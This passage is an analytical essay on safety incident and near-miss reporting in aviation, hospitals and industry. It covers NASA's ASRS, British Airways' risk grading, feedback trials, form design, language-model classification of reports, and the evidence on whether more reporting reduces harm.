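The feedback most reporters can expect is Callback, the newsletter NASA has published every month since 1979. It prints excerpts from reports, without names, and draws lessons from them. Reason thought such newsletters both informed reporters and congratulated them on what their reports had achieved. The April 2026 issue credits ASRS with considerable input into the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight. It also lists by subject the 36 alerts NASA sent in February, 13 of them about airports, but gives no outcomes.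 The issue marks the programme's fiftieth anniversary and is naturally flattering about it. Still, a pilot who reads that reports like hers helped change a rule has some reason to file another.

### Flywise and the risk matrix

British Airways told its crews more about what it was doing with their reports. Its Safety Services department published Flywise, a monthly bulletin of 18 to 20 pages with analyses of trends and short accounts of incidents, grouped by aircraft fleet. Each incident had a letter showing its level of risk and a label showing what action the airline was taking.

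The letter came from a grid that combined how serious the event would be with how likely it was to happen again:

| Severity | Low chance of recurrence | Medium chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | C | B | A |
| Medium | D | C | B |
| Low | E | D | C |

A meant severe risk, B high, C medium, D low and E minimal.

Suppose a crew work out their take-off speeds for the full length of a runway and then accept a controller's offer to join it partway along. The co-pilot notices the error as they line up, and they stop and recalculate. A crew who missed it could run out of runway, so the analysts rate the severity as high. Because they have never seen this error before, they rate the chance of recurrence as low, which gives the event a C. The next month, two more crews report the same error, so the analysts raise the chance to medium and the event becomes a B.

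The action label changes as the work goes on. At first it is "active investigation", because nobody fully understands how to prevent the slip. The analysts then discover that crews check their speeds before controllers usually offer the shorter take-off. The airline decides to add a second check, and the label becomes "action required" until the new procedure is in force. It then changes to "action monitored" while the analysts watch for further reports. British Airways had a fourth label, "report monitored", for events that somebody had already acted on and that Safety Services did not need to investigate further.

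If no more reports arrive, the analysts can lower their estimate of the chance of recurrence, and the event goes back to C. The grid never puts a high-severity event below C, or a low-severity event above C, however often it happens. A minor event that happens every day can therefore get the same letter as a rare event that could destroy an aircraft, which may be one reason the analysts Duke met had upgraded many minor but repetitive events.

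The grid grades an event by what could happen next time. The operators at the Dutch chemical plant judged their slips by how they had ended, and most of them would probably not have reported this one. A pilot who sees in Flywise that a harmless slip was graded B can learn that the airline wants such slips reported. Reason has no evidence that pilots learned this. The growth in reporting at British Airways doesn't show that they did, because Order 608 also encouraged crews to report.

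### Does feedback bring in more reports?

Staff say that a lack of feedback discourages them from reporting. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 31.3% of health professionals said that hearing nothing back discouraged them, about the same share as complained of long and complex forms. A junior doctor interviewed for *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African public hospitals, said of the reports that "we don't even know what happens to them".

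*Barriers and facilitators to improving patient safety learning systems* (Mahmoud, Thavorn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 interview-based and similar studies covering 781 hospital staff. In ten of those studies, people had lost trust in the reporting system because feedback was poor or missing. Only 31 of the 375 barriers and facilitators identified in the review concerned feedback and shared lessons, mainly because researchers had asked far more about filing reports than about what happened afterwards. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence covers what staff believe, not measured effects.

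A newsletter may not satisfy people who want to know about their own report. *Incident reporting systems* compares two divisions of a hospital where a department newsletter, "Closing the Loop", came out twice a year. A nurse in obstetrics and neonatal care found it "very general" and not specific about the reports she and her colleagues had filed. Staff occasionally heard more, especially if invited to give their view at a quality meeting.

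Very few researchers have introduced feedback to staff and then counted their reports. At Cedars-Sinai, a 915-bed hospital in Los Angeles, Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025) tried a method that combines feedback with other steps, described in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*. Nurses on a ward help choose one kind of medication error to focus on, and the safety team encourages them to report it. The team investigates, the ward's leaders decide what to change, and the nurses hear what the team found and what will change.

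The first trial, in early 2019, covered two wards with 181 nurses. The safety team discussed the reports with staff every week at short shift-change meetings. Reports rose from four a week to ten, and the share that were near misses rose from 6% to 47%. Near-miss reports therefore rose from about one a month to nearly five a week, while all other reports rose by less than half.

This is a striking change, but it may have lasted only as long as the seven-week trial, which had no comparison group. Seferian and colleagues had picked wards with engaged staff and interested leaders. They also specifically asked for near misses, so the nurses may have been responding to the request more than to the feedback.

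Reporting fell instead in a second trial, held on another ward in 2022 with a more carefully designed version. Nurses filed 48 medication reports in the six months before the trial and 41 during its six months. They had chosen to focus on errors involving the drug-dispensing machine, yet reports about it fell from 18 to 8. The ward's nursing staff more than doubled during the wider pilot, so reports per nurse may have fallen even further.

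Seferian and colleagues suspect that their own presence was to blame, because nurses could tell them about a problem in person instead of writing it up. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers emailed the ward's plan to the nurses only at the end of the process, after the ward's director had approved it. Many of the 41 reports probably came in before the nurses had seen the plan. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of asking for reports than about the effect of responding to them.

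Seferian and colleagues know of no earlier randomized trial of any attempt to improve hospital incident reporting. They are now running one on 20 wards. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* describes the closest earlier study, a controlled trial in Australia by Evans and colleagues (2007). Evans and colleagues compared ten hospital units that received a package of changes with ten that did not. The package combined better feedback with intensive training, new ways to report and a different way of handling reports, so the trial could not show the effect of feedback alone. The new trial has the same limitation.

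Staff may also see visible use of their reports as feedback. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, a survey-based study in Japan, suggests this about hospitals that analyse the causes of reported events or turn them into manuals and case studies. This is plausible, but hospitals that receive more reports also have more to analyse, so the reporting may lead to the analysis rather than the other way round.

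### Filing cabinets

Feedback is only useful if someone has acted on the report. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) argues that health care copied the wrong part of aviation's system. In airlines, a report is a brief and often inaccurate prompt for an investigation, and managers have to account for the improvements that follow. Hospitals adopted the forms and databases but not the investigators. Macrae writes that health care "has simply reproduced the filing cabinets", referring to the 47 cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989 and lacked the staff to search.

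In the 2025 audit, the inspector general found that hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events that the auditors could assess, and had made improvements after 11, such as training staff or watching patients more closely.

The true investigation rate across all 94 captured events is between 18%, if hospitals investigated none of the 46 events that the auditors couldn't assess, and 67%, if they investigated all of them. These events harmed patients, and hospitals seem unlikely to investigate near misses more often.

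According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals told the auditors that they hadn't investigated because the harm was not preventable, was a known complication, or had a cause they already knew and had dealt with. If a ward has already replaced a faulty pump, a formal inquiry may well be pointless, but the nurse who reported the pump should still hear about the replacement. Otherwise, she may reasonably conclude that nobody read her report. The other two reasons are weaker, since a hospital can hardly know that an infection was unavoidable without looking into how it happened.

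HHS OIG recommended that hospital inspectors give priority to the Medicare rule on quality improvement, which it saw as a way to hold hospitals accountable for harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was closed without action in November 2025.

Macrae's essay is an argument, not a study, and he had a stake in it because he sat on the advisory group for a new national body that would investigate patient safety incidents in England. His comparison is also a little too generous to aviation. It fits British Airways as it was by 2000, with its own analysts and with line departments that had to respond, much better than it fits ASRS. ASRS cannot order anyone to act, and by the early 2000s it was getting replies to at most about a third of its alerts.

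The second trial at Cedars-Sinai strongly supports him on one point, though. The team found 21 factors that contributed to errors with the dispensing machine. Interviews turned up 20 of them and written reports only four, with three appearing in both. Nurses most often mentioned interruptions, which occurred because the machine stood in an open area beside the nurses' station. They had not reported interruptions because they happened all the time. The ward's leaders put a "quiet zone" sign on the machine and had staff postpone non-urgent phone calls during the morning medication round.

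Macrae thinks that even good feedback leaves staff too passive. They log a problem and wait for someone else to fix it, or they fix it themselves and tell nobody, as the Dutch operators did. He would rather involve them in the investigation. They would then already know what it found, so nobody would have to decide what to tell them.

### Why organizations fail to answer

Organizations sometimes act on a report but leave the reporter thinking they ignored it. *Effective speak-up arrangements for whistle-blowers* (2016), which Wim Vandekerckhove and colleagues wrote for ACCA, an international body for accountants, examines how this happens. They studied a hospital trust in England, a bank, an engineering company and a central government in South East Asia, and interviewed 26 people who ran or oversaw the systems for staff to raise concerns. These systems were meant for reporting wrongdoing,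 but interviewees in all four organizations said that at least half of the concerns were about something else.

Anonymity was one obstacle to feedback. Someone at the bank sent the same anonymous concern three times. The bank had investigated and found nothing to support it, but had no way of telling the sender. At the hospital trust, an anonymous concern reached the board, but the investigation was slow. The employee assumed that managers had ignored it and went to the regulator, which authorised an inspection.

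Privacy rules and possible legal proceedings also limit what an organization can reveal about an accused colleague. Some managers relied on rumour instead. A central government official explained that staff would notice when a manager lost his post and that "smart employees" would work out why.

The hospital trust responded better to concerns that accused nobody. It published its answers on the staff intranet, including one to a nurse who had asked whether playing the radio during operations put patients at risk. It also put an employee who had raised an operational problem on the team that solved it. Most near-miss reports also accuse nobody, and the legal obstacles to answering them should be smaller. But Vandekerckhove and colleagues interviewed the people who ran the systems about these changes, not the staff who used the systems, and did not measure whether the changes led more people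 to speak up.

Detailed answers can also expose the reporter. Flywise grouped its incidents by fleet, which narrowed down the possible crews, and colleagues who had heard about an aborted line-up could probably have guessed who was involved. A manager at the bank wanted to use past cases in training but couldn't see how to do it "without the individuals who raise issues feeling a little bit compromised". An organization can avoid this by giving the full outcome privately to the reporter and publishing a vaguer version for everyone else. The collector then has to keep the reporter's name, or another way to reach her, until the investigation ends. NASA chose not to do this, so its reporters get no personal answer.

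Replying to reporters also takes a lot of work. ASRS receives more than 10,000 reports a month. If NASA could still reach the people who filed them, spending ten minutes on each reply would take about 1,700 hours a month, the full-time work of ten or eleven people. A reply based on an investigation takes far more work. At Cedars-Sinai, the second trial drew on ten interviews, 12 published papers and several meetings with managers to deal with one kind of error on one ward. Seferian and colleagues concluded that a hospital might be able to use the method for only a few problems a year.

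An organization that promises everyone a full answer and then falls behind will confirm the doubts of sceptical staff. ACCA warns that encouraging people to speak up without a robust system for responding is likely to do harm. An organization could more safely promise everyone a prompt acknowledgement, promise a full outcome only for the reports it investigates, and tell the other reporters why it is not investigating theirs. It should also give people a rough date for an answer. The anonymous employee at the hospital trust might then have waited before going to the regulator.

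## Making a report easy to file

Some staff trust the reporting system and expect an answer, but still don't report because they have no time. Among the nurses in Sichuan, lack of time was the most common barrier after fear of blame. Reason's fifth condition is that reports should be easy to make. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, he writes that this depends on the form's length, format and content, on privacy while people fill it in, and on a way to return it that takes no work.

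### From the event to a finished report

Suppose a nurse types ten times the right rate into an infusion pump and corrects it before she connects the patient. To report this, she has to notice the error, know that the hospital wants to hear about it, find the form, describe what happened and perhaps answer questions later. The hospital can lose her report at any of these steps.

If an infusion pump rejects a number and the nurse types it again, she may never think of it as an error. In that case, even a very short form won't get her to report it.

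A worker may notice an error but see nothing worth reporting, as the Dutch operators did with slips they had already corrected. Training can help. A review of airport practice by the US National Academies describes an airport that received more reports after it trained people. The airport concluded that they had not known what to report or how. The review also cites a hospital that renamed its programme "Condition Reporting" to avoid the negative sound of "incident". Within a year, staff were reporting less serious matters than before. Both changes may be partly due to the attention that any new effort attracts.

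The person reporting then has to find the form. Many of the airports in the review let the public report hazards online, but some of the web pages were hard to find or were meant for general comments. Hospital staff in the studies reviewed by Mahmoud and colleagues suggested a plastic pocket card explaining how to report, and the option of reporting by telephone. NASA still leaves paper forms in crew rooms so that nobody is excluded, although it expected only 240 of the roughly 126,000 reports ASRS would receive in 2025 to be on paper.

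Describing the event usually takes the most time. In 12 of the 22 studies that Mahmoud and colleagues reviewed, staff complained of complex systems or of forms that asked for unnecessary information. In three studies, they had to record the same event twice, for example in the patient's file and in the reporting system.

Airlines have largely removed this duplication for ASRS by forwarding the reports that staff file with them. In 2010, ASRS received roughly 15,000 reports directly and 46,000 through airlines, based on the shares for the first eight months in Connell's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2011). NASA's *Supporting Statement* to the White House budget office gives about 19,000 and 107,000 for 2025. Reports through airlines more than doubled, while direct reports rose by less than a third. Convenience probably explains some of the difference, but not all of it, because more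 airlines joined over these years.

NASA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes to complete. It uses the same figure for every form and every way of filing, which suggests that it assumed the figure rather than measured it. Still, members of the public who commented on the estimate thought it reasonable. At the wages NASA assumes, half an hour of a pilot's time is worth $30. That is slightly more than NASA spends to process a report, which is roughly $24, or about $3 million a year in total.

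Finally, an analyst may have questions about a report, but the nurse may have forgotten the details, left the hospital or reported anonymously. Mahmoud and colleagues mention a suggestion that electronic systems should refuse incomplete reports. This would reduce the need for follow-up questions, but a nurse who can't remember the pump's model number at the end of a night shift might give up on the report.

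### Specific questions and open questions

O'Leary and Chappell, whom Reason quotes, point out that a long form puts people off and a short one may not collect enough information. They describe a similar trade-off between specific and open questions. Specific questions are quick to answer, but people can report only what the designer thought to ask about. Open questions about what people perceived, judged, decided and did let them tell the whole story, but take longer to answer and usually need more analysts.

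On British Airways' first confidential questionnaire, pilots answered a few specific questions, including whether an error had been a slip or a mistake. A slip is a failure to carry out the right plan, such as pressing the wrong button, and a mistake is a wrong plan. The form listed possible causes under each type, and the pilot answered yes or no to each. The causes listed for slips and lapses (forgetting a step) included tiredness, time pressure, lack of stimulation and the layout of the flight deck. Those for mistakes included misleading manuals or displays, insufficient training and crew cooperation.

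O'Leary illustrates the difficulty with an invented incident. A crew are taxiing at a busy airfield while sorting out their load figures with the company by radio. The co-pilot has too much to do but doesn't feel able to tell the captain, and forgets the pre-take-off checks. As they apply power, a horn warns them that they haven't set the flaps, and they abandon the take-off.

On the old form, the co-pilot would have called this a lapse and answered yes to the question about time pressure. But the form listed crew cooperation among the causes of mistakes, so even a co-pilot who understood it perfectly might have had nowhere to explain that the atmosphere on the flight deck had kept them quiet.

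Most pilots did not understand the categories well, and the airline's analysts doubted some of the answers. Several pilots also complained that the questions sounded negative, though one question asked what had gone right. The airline worried that the negative tone would deter others from reporting.

In 1995 it introduced a questionnaire with open questions, using aviation terms pilots knew but no psychological jargon. One question was how the crew had first responded and how they had worked out what technical and personal issues were involved. Another was whether the flight information had been clear and the controls unambiguous, and if not, how to improve them.

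Pilots no longer had to classify their own errors. According to O'Leary, some 3,500 pilots and engineers could each interpret the old categories in their own way, but now a dozen volunteer analysts from the flight crews applied one agreed scheme. They recorded what the crew had done, including any error and how well its members had worked together. They also recorded whether the organization, the environment, or personal factors such as complacency had influenced the crew. In the invented incident, the analysts could record both the forgotten checks and the co-pilot's silence.

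The new form made more work for analysts, who could turn the old yes/no answers straight into bar charts but had to read the new ones. At the first year's rate of 550 responses, each of the 12 analysts would have had to read about one a week.

Reason writes that the reliability of the analysis "improved dramatically", but gives no measurements. A dozen people with shared definitions will be more consistent than 3,500 without them, but they could still be consistently wrong, since none of them had been on the flight deck at the time.

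### Events that nobody has to report

British Airways could also learn of events without a report. Its Special Event Search and Master Analysis programme scanned the data recorder from every flight for anything outside safe norms, such as an approach that was too fast. Crews didn't have to notice the event, decide whether it qualified or fill in a form. The airline stored all these events in its database, but it still needed crews to explain the most serious ones, so the union representative, who alone knew the crews' names, had to talk to them.

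NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), the August issue of Callback, includes a report of a private pilot who flew half a mile into the controlled airspace around Monterey, California, and left after about a minute. The aircraft was broadcasting its position, so a computer could have detected the incursion and measured it more accurately than the pilot could.

But the track would not have shown why the pilot was there. The pilot had called the controllers at least four times from south of Carmel, with no reply, and had descended to pass beneath the outer part of the airspace. The pilot then turned to follow the coast because the aircraft carried no life-saving equipment for a flight far from land. The pilot wrote that radio reception there had been poor for many years and that a transceiver on a nearby ridge would solve the problem.

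From the track alone, the FAA might have concluded that the pilot was careless. The report also suggests a gap in radio coverage that could affect other pilots. NASA doesn't verify these reports, and this pilot had a motive to blame the radio, but also admitted a loss of awareness and a poor choice of route. Recordings are useful for checking accounts like this one.

Recorders also miss events in which the aircraft does nothing unusual. If a crew line up with the wrong take-off speeds, notice in time and recalculate, the recorder shows a short wait and a normal take-off. The airline also still depends on a person's judgement about which events matter, because an engineer has to set limits in advance for what counts as abnormal.

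### Twelve thousand reports a month

Making reports easier to file can leave the collector with more than it can analyse. ASRS received 11,992 reports in June 2026, about 570 per working day. Two analysts screen each report, and if each spent five minutes on it, screening alone would need about 12 full-time analysts.

Some of the reports describe the same event. According to Connell, analysts matched about 20% of reports in this way in 2010. US charter operators have a similar programme. According to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, its 2,079 reports that year described 1,458 events.

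Few reports get a full analysis and a place in the public database. In 1998 NASA received 34,348 reports and added 8,402 incidents to the database, about one for every four reports. The FAA's *Business Rules* for using the data put the share of reports entered at under 20%, and AOPA's more recent figure is about 7%, which would be about 8,800 of the 126,000 reports expected in 2025. NASA therefore seems to study about as many events in depth as it did in 1998, although the number of reports has nearly quadrupled. The comparison is rough because one incident can combine several reports.

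Money is one likely reason. While she was director, Connell told InvestigateWest that ASRS had received the same funding every year since 1997 and had about ten part-time experts to review reports.

NASA keeps some information from all the other reports, but not the reporters' own accounts. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a screening dataset that covered all 219,092 reports received from 2008 to 2011 without these accounts. Researchers can use it to count events such as altitude errors, but not to find out why they happened. One or two analysts therefore read most accounts only once, though each takes half an hour to write.

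A collector that studies one report in 14 could instead ask everyone for a few lines and request a full account only from the people it selects, which would save reporters a lot of time. But analysts would have to choose reports based on very little information, and people would have to recall details days after the event. Collecting full accounts first and then phoning reporters avoids both problems.

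According to one study that Mahmoud and colleagues reviewed, mass reporting can interfere with accurate analysis, and some hospital staff wanted to concentrate on serious incidents. That would make the analysts' work easier, but staff already tend to leave out near misses, and a hospital that told them to report only serious events would probably lose most of its other reports.

Staff may also tire of filing reports. In the charter programme, reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests several reasons, including the season, safer flying and a possible drop in participation. In its annual overview, the foundation calls the decline encouraging but promises to make sure "Reporting Fatigue" is not a factor.

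A fall in the number of reports could mean that flying is getting safer or that pilots are tired of filling in forms. The number of reports per event might help tell these apart. It was about 1.4 in 2025, since two crew members often report the same event. If pilots were growing tired of reporting, the second crew member would probably be the first to stop, and the ratio would fall. It should stay about the same if flying were getting safer.

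### Sorting reports with language models

When NASA asked for public comments on its forms in 2025, people suggested a mobile version with voice input, questions that adapt to earlier answers, and language models to summarize the reports. These changes could ease the trade-off that O'Leary and Chappell described. Speaking is quicker than typing, and if software does the first sorting, the collector can ask more open questions. Adaptive questions could also collect some of the details an analyst would otherwise phone to get, while the reporter still remembers the event, and they would work for anonymous reporters too.

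Hospitals in the Swedish region of Västmanland, which record about 13,000 incidents a year, tested whether a language model could sort their reports. More than 500 people had classified the earlier reports, with much the same inconsistency that British Airways had found among its pilots. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini to decide whether a report concerned a medication error. When they gave it examples of the existing classifications, it agreed with the staff only about half the time. It did better after they wrote down the rules of thumb that experienced pharmacists used.

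In the final version, the model classified each report three times and reviewed its answer each time, giving six verdicts. Krifors and colleagues suggest accepting a verdict when at least five of the six agree and sending the other reports to a person. On 200 new reports, the model's classification matched that of two expert pharmacists in 192 cases (96%). It chose the same subcategory, such as prescription or dispensing, in 76.5%. In one error, it apparently mistook the name of a sales catalogue for a drug name.

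The 96% probably overstates how well the model would find medication errors among all reports. Krifors and colleagues describe the 200 test reports as medication error reports, so most of them presumably concerned medication. Only 5–6% of incidents in the region do, or about 700 a year. If the model wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, it would add nearly 500 false alarms a year. Pharmacists could check those far more quickly than read all 13,000 reports, and newer models would probably make fewer errors.

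A commenter on NASA's forms warned that any automated processing without guaranteed anonymity would harm aviation safety. Pilots who trust NASA's analysts may not trust a technology company with their names. An organization that collects reports could address this by running a small model on its own computers. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (Ahmadi, 2025) describes a version of Llama 3.1 trained to classify the human factors behind aviation accidents. The model has 8 billion parameters, small enough for a single good workstation, and it beat two larger general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on key measures. Near-miss reports may be harder to classify, since they often contain only one person's account and no investigation.

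## Whether more reporting makes an organization safer

Organizations collect near-miss reports to prevent harm, but most of the evidence for Reason's five conditions concerns the number of reports. That number depends on both how many events happen and how likely staff are to report them, so it can rise whether an organization is becoming safer or more dangerous.

### What a count of reports can hide

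The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 medication near misses in a year and staff report 10% of them, so it receives 100 reports. The hospital then fixes some of the causes and persuades staff that reporting is safe. The next year there are 500 near misses and staff report 40% of them, so the hospital receives 200 reports. Managers who see only the reports might think near misses have doubled, when they have halved.

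The same 200 reports could have come about in other ways:

| | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Next year, if the hospital is safer and staff report more | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Next year, if only reporting has changed | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Next year, if only safety has changed, for the worse | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

Falls in reporting are just as ambiguous. The decline in the US charter programme continued in the first half of 2026, when operators filed 760 reports, well under half the total for 2025. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's mid-year review, ACSF (2026), says that reports of aircraft coming too close to one another fell even though air traffic increased. The foundation finds this encouraging and does not think that fewer people are reporting, but it acknowledges that the data cannot yet show how much the actual risk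 has changed.

A more informative figure in the review is the number of reports about events that the FAA also hears about in other ways, such as declared emergencies. It fell from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to under 30 a quarter. Pilots gain most from filing when the FAA already knows what happened, so they are unlikely to have lost interest in reporting these events. Unless the operators were also flying less, the drop is fairly good evidence that fewer such events happened.

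### Estimating the total from two sources

An organization can estimate how many events it has missed if it has a second way of finding them. Suppose hospital staff report 60 medication errors in a month. Auditors then read the patients' records without looking at the reports and find 90 errors, 18 of which staff had reported.

Staff therefore reported 18 of the auditors' 90 errors, or 20%. If they reported the same share of the errors that the auditors missed, the 60 reports are 20% of the total, so the total is 60 × 90 / 18 = 300. The two lists together contain 132 different errors, so nobody found the other 168. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

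The estimate is imprecise when few errors appear on both lists. With 18 on both, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 200 to 400.

It also assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an error's chance of being on the other. This is often false, because some errors are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose that 100 of the 300 errors are conspicuous. Staff report 50 of these and auditors find 60. Of the other 200, staff report only 10 and auditors find 30. Staff still report 60 errors in total and auditors still find 90, but now about 31 errors are on both lists, nearly all of them conspicuous. The formula gives a total of about 170 errors, so staff seem to have reported 35% of them when they reported 20%.

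The hospital could estimate each kind of error separately and add the estimates together. That works well for the conspicuous errors, but only one or two of the less conspicuous ones would be on both lists. The estimate for those would be 300 with one match and 150 with two, so the hospital would need to collect data for much longer.

The estimate would be too low if auditors read the reports before the records, because they would know where to look. It would be too high if nurses who had filed a report wrote less in the patient's record, or if the reports were too vague for auditors to match. The method also leaves out errors that nobody noticed and that left no trace, because they appear in neither source.

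Airlines could compare crews' reports with data from flight recorders, but these sources are not independent either. Johnson notes in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of his book on incident reporting, that people often credit the success of aviation reporting to the fear of being exposed anyway, the motive Duke saw at British Airways. If so, crews are most likely to report the events that the recorder catches, and the estimated total will be too low.

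An organization can use an independent audit, like the inspector general's, to estimate what share of events staff report, without counting every event. Johnson cites a finding by Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists that self-reporting picks up only about 30% of the incidents that an independent audit detects.

### Hospital units with more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals, where trained investigators spent six months looking for errors. They read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. Edmondson also surveyed the nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their unit and its nurse manager, and 159 of the 289 replied.

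Contrary to her expectation, error rates were higher in units that rated their managers more highly. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. The correlation between the error rate and the quality of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the units in the same order.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit was clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

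In Edmondson's data, errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, while errors they also found in the charts had a correlation of 0.31. If the well-led units had really made more errors, the two correlations should have been about equally strong. The gap supports her explanation only weakly, because with just eight units it could easily be due to chance.

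She acknowledges that her data cannot separate the errors people made from the errors that became known, and she only speculates that open units make fewer errors. The study is therefore good evidence against ranking units by reported errors, because a hospital that did so might praise the unit where nurses were most afraid of their manager. But it does not show that the units with more reports harmed fewer patients.

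Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* describes a later study by Hannes Leroy and colleagues. They asked 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals whether head nurses acted on what they said about safety, then looked at the errors those teams reported six months later. Measuring leadership before errors makes it easier to tell cause from effect. But a count of reported errors isn't enough to support the headline, because it can fall when nurses make fewer errors or when they report fewer of the errors they make.

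### Did harm fall as reporting rose?

Reason's main evidence that reporting improved safety comes from British Airways. According to *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the airline's air safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, but the number graded severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995.

Changes in reporting are unlikely to explain this drop. Serious events are the hardest to hide, and if crews had reported 90% of the most dangerous ones in 1993, they would have had to report only 30% two years later to produce the drop, even though the airline was receiving far more reports overall by then.

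But there are other possible explanations. The airline's own analysts assigned the grades and may have become less pessimistic about events happening again, perhaps with good reason if the airline had fixed the cause. Reason doesn't give the number of reports behind the percentage, so chance may have played a part. If flying did become safer, much of the improvement could have come from the airline's scanning of flight recorders or from better training.

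Two Swedish studies, which Reason took from a 1993 review by Guastello, are less encouraging. They mainly concerned injuries to individual workers. In the first, a workplace introduced an incident reporting scheme. Workers suggested more improvements, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In the follow-up, participants learned to recognise and interpret critical incidents. Accidents were as frequent as before, but the severity of injuries fell by 56%.

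Reason concluded that people need to be very clear about what counts as an incident. The Dutch diary study supports him, since operators left out slips they didn't think the system was meant to cover. But the Swedish training may have reduced injuries directly, by making people notice danger and step back, without affecting reporting.

A drop in severity can also depend on very few injuries. Suppose a workplace measures severity by total days lost, and 20 injuries cause 200 lost days in a year, 112 of them from one badly broken leg. If the next year is identical except that nobody breaks a leg, severity drops by 56% and the number of injuries drops by one.

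Later studies in industry have found that injuries fell after near-miss programmes began. In *Near-miss reporting system as an occupational injury preventive intervention in manufacturing*, Lander, Eisen and colleagues (2011) studied recordable injuries, those serious enough that US law requires employers to log them, at an American electrical plant from 1999 to 2006. The injury rate fell by about 16% a year. Over seven years that would add up to about 70%, though the margin of error runs from 19% to 89%.

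It is hard to credit near-miss reports with most of the fall in injuries. The plant received only 261 reports in eight years, and it may have learned more from the 1,205 minor injuries it also logged. Without a similar plant for comparison, nobody knows how far injuries would have fallen without the reports.

Mckay's *Measures of Effect* found a much bigger increase in reporting on a large petrochemical construction project, where near-miss reports rose by 966% after a new programme began in March 2011. Recordable injuries fell significantly, while cases needing only first aid fell slightly. Periods with more near-miss reports tended to have fewer recordable injuries, but the correlation was only −0.34, so reporting accounted for about 12% of the variation in injuries.

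Some of the 966% came from a change in the definition of a near miss. The danger of construction work also changes from one phase of a project to the next, so injuries might have fallen without the programme. Mckay helped introduce and run the programme he evaluated. He cites even larger effects from oil and gas, including a suggestion that a tenfold increase in offshore near-miss reporting may lead to 60% fewer injuries that cause lost working time. He also cites the electrical plant, but gives its improvement as 0.84% a year, about a twentieth of the real figure.

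Accidents in the Danish part of the North Sea became rarer over the years, while near-miss reporting became more important, according to *Can We Use Near-Miss Reports for Accident Prevention?* (Rasmussen, Drupsteen and Dyreborg, 2013). But the industry had been trying to reduce accidents in many ways, so the two trends would probably have appeared together even if reporting had contributed little.

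### From a report to a safer workplace

A report can prevent harm only if it leads somebody to do something differently. Bridges (2000), in *Get Near Misses Reported*, describes a company that entered its near misses in a database and found that the most common was a suspended crane load slipping, and the second most common was employees walking under suspended loads. Each report might have seemed trivial on its own, but together they showed that a serious accident was likely. When managers shared these findings, people stopped walking under the loads.

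In a similar example from Mckay, workers kept reporting that people had crossed barricades into another crew's area. At a weekly lunch for foremen, the managers of two neighbouring areas found that nobody had clearly decided where one area ended or who looked after the barricades. They settled both questions, and the reports stopped.

In both cases, someone put the reports together and had the authority to act. By contrast, Johnson describes a Canadian corporal who wrote to a military safety magazine to complain that nothing came of his hazard reports. Investigators found that his supervisors had failed to act on or register four legitimate reports, and that two supervisors had torn up two of them.

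Organizations can also learn the wrong thing from a report. In 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry estimated that the railway industry had attributed about 85% of such incidents to driver error. Cullen thought that drivers' readiness to accept blame, encouraged by the no-blame culture, might have contributed to the poor analysis. A driver who will not face punishment has little reason to dispute being blamed. The industry had plenty of information about trains passing red signals, but a different explanation, such as a signal that was hard to see, would have led it to look for different remedies.

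### Rewards for reporting, and for silence

Some employers reward staff for reporting. One company in Bridges's paper gave away tickets to local college basketball games for each near miss reported. Its ratio of reported near misses to accidents rose from about 1 to a high of 25 during the basketball season, then settled at about 10 after the tickets stopped. Bridges, a consultant to chemical companies, believes that 50 to 100 near misses happen for every accident. Most of the more than 400 chemical companies his firm dealt with received at most one near-miss report per accident.

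The lasting increase suggests that some people had formed a habit of reporting or found that it was safe. But Bridges doesn't discuss what the extra reports contained. Agnew and Uhl (2016) write in *How to improve your near miss reporting* that most near-miss systems mainly collect "softball" reports, such as paper cuts or a deer beside the road on the way to work, and events that staff could not have hidden. Rewarding each report would probably bring in more softball reports, since a paper cut earns the same ticket as a slipping crane load.

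Quotas carry the same risk. On Mckay's construction project, managers challenged everyone to report at least three to five near misses a year. They gave crews gift cards or let them leave early, sometimes for handing in the most reports. In other weeks they rewarded the person who had reported the most dangerous near miss. Another company that Bridges describes gave a monthly award for the most beneficial report, which he thinks has advantages over paying for each one. Such awards put more weight on quality, but someone has to judge the reports, and the winner has to be willing to be identified. Mckay's programme accepted anonymous reports, so it could not reward everyone who reported individually.

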